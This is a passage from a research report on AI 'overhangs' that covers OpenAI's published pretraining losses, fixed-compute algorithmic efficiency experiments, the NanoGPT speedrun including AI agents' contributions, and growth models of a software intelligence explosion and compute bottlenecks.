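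The relevant figure for an overhang on existing hardware is 2.5. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first calculation, but also that the companies repeat it every few months. Compute doesn't grow much in that time, so the bias would be small. That seems right for a single company's records, but the bias is much larger in a study that compares a 2012 model with a 2023 one, because compute grew enormously in between.

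### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released loss data that outsiders had never had. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe it as losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same piece of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI kept out of their training. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that he hoped developers would use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

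OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. The loss on a text is the average of these values over all its tokens. For example, if a model gave the correct token a probability of 50% in one place and 20% in another, its loss on those two tokens would be (0.69 + 1.61) ÷ 2, or 1.15.

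According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model would have a loss of 0.91 if it gave the correct next token a probability of 40% every time, and 0.76 if it gave 47%. These drops may matter more than their size suggests, because much of what remains in the code may be close to unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of variable name.

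Cotra and Denain of METR, which tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

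The slope of 0.022 a year for the slow period averages one big drop and a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which would have taken more than three and a half years at the average rate. It then nearly stopped falling. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, scored about the same as GPT-4.

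From GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, loss fell by about 0.043 a year on average. The recent pace is nearly four times that, which is still a large acceleration but much less than sevenfold. Any acceleration is surprising, because under the formula above each further fall in loss should take more compute than the last.

### Did OpenAI just use more compute?

Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, readers can't tell whether OpenAI found better methods or trained much larger models. One result suggests that size helps. By Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, broke from the plateau and scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5.

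Magic, a much smaller company, had already published the kind of plot Raschka asked for. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports loss at four amounts of training compute. Magic measured loss per byte of text instead of per token, which allows fair comparisons between models that divide text differently. On private code its models had not seen, increasing compute about 145-fold, from 1.12 × 10^22 to 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, cut the loss by 13%.

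OpenAI's loss has fallen by a similar proportion since GPT-5.2. If its models followed a curve like Magic's, achieving this through compute alone would have required something like a hundredfold increase within a year. This estimate is rough because the companies used different code and methods. But AI computing capacity as a whole was growing only about 2.5-fold every nine months. OpenAI could have moved chips to pretraining from other work, and the models on the plateau may have been small, so a larger scale-up probably explains part of the fall, though it is hard to believe that it explains all of it.

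Magic's record also shows how fast one developer's methods can improve. Its September 2026 methods were 505 times as efficient as those it used in late 2024, a gain of around 30-fold a year. Most of that came in two bursts, an 11-fold gain by July 2026 and a 24-fold gain by September. Some of the 505-fold gain was catching up, because Magic's 2024 methods were several times less efficient than those behind the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) it later compared itself with.

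The gain over those models was still large. Magic matched the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. Depending on the text, the reduction ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Magic chose its training data to suit programming and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news. A company can therefore report very different efficiency gains for the same models by measuring them on different text.

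### A backlog of research

The explanation most relevant to overhangs comes from the LessWrong user gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems with large training runs, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used a "compute overhang" to train several larger models in quick succession.

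gw checks the dates too. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five or six months apart, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months, so there was time for a further run or two. gw doesn't say the account is certainly true, only that it is "the null hypothesis to beat".

gw's account fits the record well. A company whose large runs keep failing should have a long plateau in loss, and OpenAI had one. Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in December in response to OpenAI's, provide another check. METR added an update on them to its analysis, which Techkoll reports. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the curves can't be compared point by point. Still,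 the sharp bend seems to be largely specific to OpenAI, as the account predicts, while a milder acceleration may be common to both.

Later models will also test the backlog account, because a backlog runs out. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 pace through 2027, two years of saved-up research can't be the reason. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months at the 2026 pace, or in 17 to 22 months at its average pace since GPT-4.

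Faster research is the main alternative explanation, and both explanations could be true. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) estimates that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of AI research so far. Davidson thinks some of the recent progress came instead from research becoming easier, for example because reinforcement learning opened up new gains. Doubling the speed of research would not by itself produce a fourfold change in slope, let alone a sevenfold one.

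If gw is right, OpenAI had a compute overhang in 2024 and 2025, because its chips could have supported better base models (models before post-training) but it lacked software that worked at that scale. The chips were probably not idle, since OpenAI also needed them for reinforcement learning and for serving its users, so the overhang was partly made up of chips it could have moved from other work. With one company controlling both the chips and the training code, the gap closed within months, much faster than programmers adapted desktop software to multicore chips.

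### Could the bend be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a researcher who has written widely on AI progress, suggested that the measurement itself might have produced the shape of OpenAI's curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. OpenAI tested every model on the same code, and an unusually easy or hard passage would have shifted all the scores in roughly the same way, so the small sample is probably not the main problem.

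A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is a better candidate. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00 per token, which looks worse even though the total is the same. If uncorrected, the switch would have hidden some of the progress since GPT-4 and made the plateau look too flat. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

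Ord also objected to the use of code. Developers have put more and more code into their training data, so newer models may predict code better without having improved as much at anything else. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by measuring open-weight models' losses on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the choice of collection hardly affected the results.

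That is fairly reassuring, but Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own code is an odd sample. If OpenAI's models wrote some of it, later models trained in similar ways might predict it unusually well.

### Benchmarks sped up at a different time

Abilities don't seem to have jumped at the same time as the bend in loss, which makes the bend less worrying. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks on one scale, began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was on its plateau, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Around then, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to more reinforcement learning.

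In 2026 the pattern reversed. Loss fell steeply, but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend. METR had presented its index shortly before in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Three of the same researchers proposed an explanation in a METR note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis that had received less review than METR's full reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. Benchmarks let them write freely, so a model can do much better on a benchmark while its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved through better text prediction in some years and through larger gains from extra tokens in others.

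Anthropic's experience supports this. Techkoll reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the scores of Anthropic's models on ECI and other measures but barely changed their loss. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace of improvement on benchmarks only once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came from the same shift to reinforcement learning, happening later, rather than from AI agents accelerating its research. That shift may well explain the benchmark results, but it can't directly explain the loss records, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

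Ivanov's study estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. It applied this section's method to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. Nineteen models is a small sample, and the leading companies' models may behave differently.

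Magic found the same gap in its own models. One of them matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss on private code and beat it on worked mathematics solutions. After brief reinforcement learning, it solved 31% of a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. Magic presumes that its rivals had used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning. Judged on pretraining alone, Magic's model would have seemed at least as good for about a sixtieth of the cost.

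### Algorithms, data, post-training and scale

Kaplan judges that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so these models used less than five times as much compute as a model from early 2023. Most of their improvement over GPT-4 came from something other than a larger final training run.

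This is the opposite of what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023, when growing compute contributed more than better algorithms. It also suggests a larger overhang than their rate of 2.8 times a year implies, since the hardware of 2023 could have supported models much closer to those of 2026. But developers also needed compute for the experiments they used to find the better methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

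Most of these estimates count anything that lowers the compute needed as algorithmic progress, including better training text. In small-scale experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, attributed a 12-fold gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to the models. The distinction affects how an overhang could close. A new training method can spread quickly, but better data may take months to collect, and a company that has it needn't share it.

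A plot of OpenAI's losses against training compute would separate the effect of scale from everything else, but it wouldn't separate algorithms from data, and it would omit post-training. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to train new models on old data, or use old methods on new data, and then give all the models the same post-training. No leading developer has published such a comparison, so the seven-fold acceleration can't be converted into a yearly efficiency gain, and it doesn't show that algorithms are now improving seven times as fast.

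These records also don't show how much inefficiency is left, because that depends on *E*, the loss that no model can remove. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown value of *E* among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. If *E* for OpenAI's code is 0.70, a model at 0.76 has already removed nearly all the loss it can. If *E* is 0.40, most of the removable loss is still there, and better software could keep lowering it for years on the same chips.

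## Experiments on training methods at fixed compute, and the growth models built on them

An overhang depends on what better software can do on existing hardware. The yearly rates in the previous section don't quite measure this, because some of the gains grew only as training runs got larger. To isolate the effect of software, researchers hold compute fixed and change only the training method.

Suppose a new method saves nothing at 10^20 FLOP, halves the compute needed at 10^22 and cuts it to a quarter at 10^24. A company whose largest runs use 10^22 FLOP gets a twofold gain as soon as it adopts the method. The second doubling arrives only after the company's training runs have grown a hundredfold, which usually means buying chips. Someone who looks back later will record a fourfold gain from software, but only the first doubling was ever an overhang. (The exception is a company that already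 owns the chips and has spread them over many smaller jobs, since it can combine them for one large run.)

### Putting old parts into a new model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. They then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

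| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary method of marking word order | Sinusoidal method | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the size of updates | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

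The gains also overlapped. When the team put back four old components at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, not the 3.55 times they would get by multiplying the four separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping components one at a time therefore exaggerates how much compute each one saves.

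The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard kind of language model before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better text and better tokenizers raises the gain to about 76 times, but 22,000 is still 290 times larger.

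Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. The team trained LSTMs with up to 20 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the loss used in the first tests, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. The fitted curves imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. The gains from the smaller changes in the table hardly grew with compute.

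A second scale-dependent improvement concerns how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of it into the model. With 100 times the compute, their formula gives a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times the text. In 2022 the team that trained a model called Chinchilla found that both should grow equally, about tenfold each in this case. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute at the scales on which Kaplan's team had tested it, but wasted more as models grew.

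Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they credit the Transformer with a 352-fold gain, the better balance with 3.7-fold and everything else with 2.6-fold, including an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. The combined gain is 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the better balance, the two changes whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it when measured in doublings.

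That total rests on a long extrapolation. The largest runs behind it used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6*ND* formula, so the team extended its curves by a factor of more than 60,000. The total would fall to 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were 25% larger. The LSTM might also have scaled better with more tuning, since developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. The comparison with Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also makes the total look closer to their estimate than it is. Their rate of 2.8 a year over a full 11 years gives the 93,000 mentioned earlier, which leaves an unexplained factor of 28 instead of the 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues report.

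The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more reliable than any of these totals. The trend is clear within the tested range, and at about the scale of 2017 the new curves give a 77-fold advantage, compared with 20- to 60-fold in earlier studies. The 2017 figure is the important one for overhangs because, if it is roughly right, the chips of 2017 could support models that would have needed dozens of times as much compute with the older design, and one new idea made that capacity usable. The advantage has grown since then because training runs have become larger.

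Without that growth in training runs, progress looks much slower. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes since 2012 may amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware. They also show that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts design on more compute every year and invented nothing, its algorithms would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

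Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the paper may understate the role of scale. It cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20, and in both the gain grew with compute. The two figures are far apart, but neither fits a constant factor of 2. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the original estimate, accepts that much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a handful of such changes.

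### New text in old models

Gundlach and colleagues used the same text throughout, so they could not test the contribution of better training data. Patel and Han tested it by combining training recipes and text from different years. They took a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from much larger scrapes of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

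Loss on any one collection of text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. On this measure, newer text gave the 12-fold efficiency gain mentioned earlier, and newer recipes gave the 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores.

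The 12-fold figure probably overstates the gain from better text for the largest models. A small model can absorb little, so choosing its training text carefully helps a lot. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages repeatedly. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until training on unfiltered text worked best. The measured gain also depends on the test, because text chosen for its educational value may simply resemble exam questions. Still, Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites other reports of six- to ninefold gains from data work, so a large effect is plausible at modest scales.

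The 3.7-fold figure, by contrast, leaves out some of the gains from better training methods. Patel and Han point out that many changes to recipes exist to make large runs possible. A method that keeps training from breaking down on thousands of chips has no benefit in a run too small to have that problem.

Better training text passes the fixed-hardware test because a developer can use it with the same chips. Collecting it may be slow, but Patel and Han mention AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could do much of this work by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and keeping the selections that work best.

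### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest, is the best public record of progress on fixed hardware. Entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28, and the fastest run wins. The hardware, text and target never change, and the main track limits the model to about 124 million active parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Entrants may change almost anything else, and they publish their code.

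The NanoGPT speedrun record started at 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, entrants cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025, stalled there until July, and then cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026, after 77 successive records, the time was 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

METR (2026) classified each of those records by where its main idea came from. Ideas copied directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6-fold. One entrant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released attention library. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, but the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 later adopted that idea, a rule for updating parameters called Muon. A third of the later records used invented ideas.

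The contest began with a familiar kind of software lag, a large gap between an ordinary program and the best published methods. A few dozen people closed this gap in about eight months. Leading AI companies would have had much less to gain, because they presumably used many of these methods already.

Most of the ideas imported for the 31-fold speedup had accumulated since GPT-2 came out in 2019, so *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the team behind the LSTM experiments, spreads the gain over seven years and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Counting only the time the speedup itself took, which was under two years, would give more than sixfold a year. The paper attributes nearly all of the speedup to performing fewer operations. Using the chips' capacity more fully contributed only about 1.1-fold, partly because the starting program was already well tuned.

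A contest for tiny models can overstate or understate how much a method would help larger ones. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has noted that some winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. But entrants would also have no reason to keep a method that helps only at 10^25 FLOP. A contest held under these rules in 2017 would have greatly understated the Transformer's eventual value.

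### AI agents in the contest

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of the four especially deep, but they resembled typical human contributions of the same period. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

Published records leave out failed attempts, so METR (2026) ran its own test in a July follow-up. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each for computing and up to five days to improve on the 78th record. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from two older models, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, were only random variation in the timings.

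On these figures, Opus 4.8 was better value than a person for the first $3,300 spent, and GPT-5.5 for the first $2,300. These amounts depend heavily on the price of human work, and both fall below $200 if that work costs only $1,000 per 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than typical human contributions.

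Other systems have done better. Wang (2026) reports that in June an AI research system from the company Recursive cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 models competed on a related track that counts training steps instead of seconds. Opus 4.8 got down to 3,018 steps, while the newer Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 within a day and 2,726 after more than a week. Prime Intellect doubts that methods found this way would necessarily scale, but the comparison between models suggests that agents are quickly getting better at this kind of search.

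### What counts as algorithmic progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is something else. He does count the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction as real algorithmic progress. He thinks other improvements to learning algorithms have probably made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

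Byrnes puts the rest into other categories, including better text, methods for handling long documents, and tuning for particular chips. He considers the long-document methods important but can't quantify them. The gains from tuning are limited, and they can also be double-counted. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and works its way back to 60%. The engineers have made the program 1.5 times as fast, but anyone who counts that as algorithmic progress and also counts all the new chips as extra compute has counted the same gain twice.

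As a check, Byrnes breaks down a result from Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 digit-reading network described earlier. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that he can now beat it on a set of benchmarks for $73. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, tuning 2.5 and better text 8, which multiply to 600. He chose these factors to fit the known drop in cost, so they show only that his account is possible.

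The experiments give him some support. The table converts each result into a yearly rate, assuming that Patel and Han's two factors multiply.

| Estimate | Training compute | Years | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, all changes | 10^16 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han, recipes and text | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 44 | 1.9 |
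| NanoGPT speedrun, same text | roughly 10^18 FLOP | 2019–2026 | 30 | 1.6 |

All of these are well below the estimates of 2.8 or more in the previous section. But the largest runs in the table used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a leading model today, so they may miss most of what matters at that scale. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, wrote in February 2026, before Magic matched a leading open-weight model with about a fiftieth of its compute. Some of that reduction came from Magic's choice of text, but the result makes a figure of less than tenfold since 2018 look low.

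### When AI systems do the research

Human researchers found most of the gains described so far, over many years. Growth models describe what might happen if AI systems took over the research while the stock of chips stayed the same. Each efficiency improvement would let those chips run more AI researchers, who would find further improvements. But good ideas usually get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In the Forethought report cited in the first section, Eth and Davidson argue that the gains from running more AI researchers could outweigh this growing difficulty, producing a "software intelligence explosion". In this report's terms, AI systems would be discovering and closing an overhang by themselves.

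The outcome depends on a number called *r*, which Davidson describes as commonly estimated from past data like this:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, because each researcher then needs half as much compute. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go as follows.

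| *r* | Extra research needed for each new doubling | Length of successive doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48 |

Progress accelerates above the threshold of 1 and gradually slows toward zero below it. Taken literally, the top row implies infinite efficiency in under two years, which is impossible, so some other limit must stop progress first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tries to allow for such limits and gives a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

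Scale-dependence is a problem for these forecasts because it inflates the top of the fraction. Past researchers got more compute to run their new methods on, but AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not. In Davidson's invented example from the previous section, a company calculates a yearly gain of about 3.3 in the usual way, but only 2.5 if it tests the new methods at the previous year's scale. Davidson thinks this correction is small and would probably not prevent an explosion.

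Whether it is small depends on how close *r* is to the threshold. If the company's research inputs doubled that year, *r* falls from 1.7 to 1.3, and the model still predicts an explosion. If they tripled, *r* falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and the same correction turns an explosion into a fizzle. (Growth rates here are logarithms, so the first figure is ln 3.3 ÷ ln 2.)

The correction is larger over longer periods. Using an earlier version of the LSTM results, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain with growing compute to a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP, which cuts the rate of progress roughly in half. That correction is probably too large for an explosion, which would start from today's much larger training runs. The right correction likely lies between Davidson's quarter and Forethought's half.

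Forethought also makes an argument in the other direction. If each new scale of computing makes a new set of methods worthwhile, researchers may have barely begun to explore the set that suits today's chips. AI researchers could then find many more of these methods without more hardware. This is possible, but if it is true, past rates are a poor guide to future ones, which weakens any forecast based on *r*.

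The speedrun provides a little evidence on diminishing returns. METR estimates that each 1% speedup took about the same amount of human work as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If that held everywhere, ideas would not be getting harder to find and *r* would be very high. The finding is tentative because METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range, and because an AI system estimated most of the working times by reading the code.

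### Research needs chips too

A fixed stock of chips might limit how many experiments AI researchers can run, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. Suppose both matter equally at first, and a company then gets 100 times as much research labour but no extra chips for experiments. In their model, research output rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, about twofold if σ is 0.5, and not at all if σ is zero. When σ is 0.5, the model gives the same formula as Amdahl's law. With compute fixed and labour multiplied by *n*, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/*n*), which is also the speedup of a program on *n* cores when half of its work can run in parallel.

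When σ is below 1, more labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time, so how far the companies shifted towards compute suggests how well it can replace researchers. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. But as leading models grow, realistic experiments may have to grow with them. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, the estimate was about zero.

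Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data set has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and makes a result close to zero almost unavoidable. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first estimate depends on how they calculate compute prices, and a different method lowers it to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

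*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. It applies this assumption to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In its model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections of its computing budget, AI systems would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability would be seven years.

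These delays are what would follow from a strict compute bottleneck. They are not evidence that one exists, because the model excludes a software-only explosion by assumption. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that time horizons rose fairly steadily with training compute, though they note that other theories predict the same pattern.

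The usual reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-sized result, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. This works well for improvements that save the same share of compute at every scale, but badly for scale-dependent ones, which may look useless or even harmful in a small test. If the largest gains come from scale-dependent methods, as the LSTM experiments suggest, scale-dependence makes the compute bottleneck worse as well as lowering *r*.

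A second reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps if researchers only need to reach a fixed level of performance, but not if they need tests close in size to the best current model, because that model can use the same algorithms on all the compute available. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need tests close to that size.

The speedrun offers evidence both that ideas limit progress and that compute does. One leading contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." He and another contributor had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on chips for all their records. But a record run takes less than two minutes and costs about 60 cents at Karpathy's rental price, so compute could hardly have been the obstacle. The agents in METR's test, which always had 32 chips available, spent 70–90% of their budgets on experiments.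 METR thinks they used the chips wastefully, so better judgement about which experiments to run could save a lot.

Recent growth models still differ on whether to include these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes shortages of human labour, experimental compute and training compute, any of which can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how quickly AI systems can take over tasks that only people can currently do, and deliberately leaves out compute bottlenecks. An explosion in a model without compute bottlenecks shows only that the need for human labour wouldn't prevent one.

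*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that new experiments are now the best way to settle the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their newest methods perform at the previous year's scale. Davidson's tests would probably be fairly cheap for the companies, since they would need less compute than current training runs.

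## Whether progress jumps after a pause or a new method

The growth models in the previous section keep the stock of chips fixed while software improves. A common argument against pausing AI development, introduced in the first section, concerns the reverse case, in which development stops while chips keep improving. According to this argument, when the pause ends, developers can train with far more compute than before, and capabilities jump to the level they would have reached on the old trend.

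### The argument against a pause

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Heninger explains that such a leap would be worrying because it would leave safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to each new level of ability, than steady progress would. Someone who was sure that a pause would cause such a leap might therefore prefer not to pause. OpenAI used a version of this argument in February 2023, when it said that progress was more likely to be gradual if very capable AI arrived early, because the compute overhang would be smaller.

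In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likewise thinks that halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would probably be a blunder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a pause, but not because of overhangs. In a passage quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

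Better chips alone would fall far short of returning AI development to its old trend immediately after a pause. Suppose that the largest training runs normally grow fourfold a year, with 1.4-fold coming from chips that do more per dollar and the rest from bigger budgets. Over five years, that trend would have multiplied training compute by 4^5, or about 1,000. Developers who returned from a five-year ban with their old budgets could afford only 1.4^5, or about 5.4, times as much compute as before. They would also lack the algorithms that five years of research would have produced. To return to the old trend immediately, they would need someone to have kept building data centres throughout the ban.

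That could happen if the ban covered only new models. In 2026, customers already wanted to use existing models more than the supply of chips allowed, so companies might well keep buying chips during a pause and switch them to training afterward.

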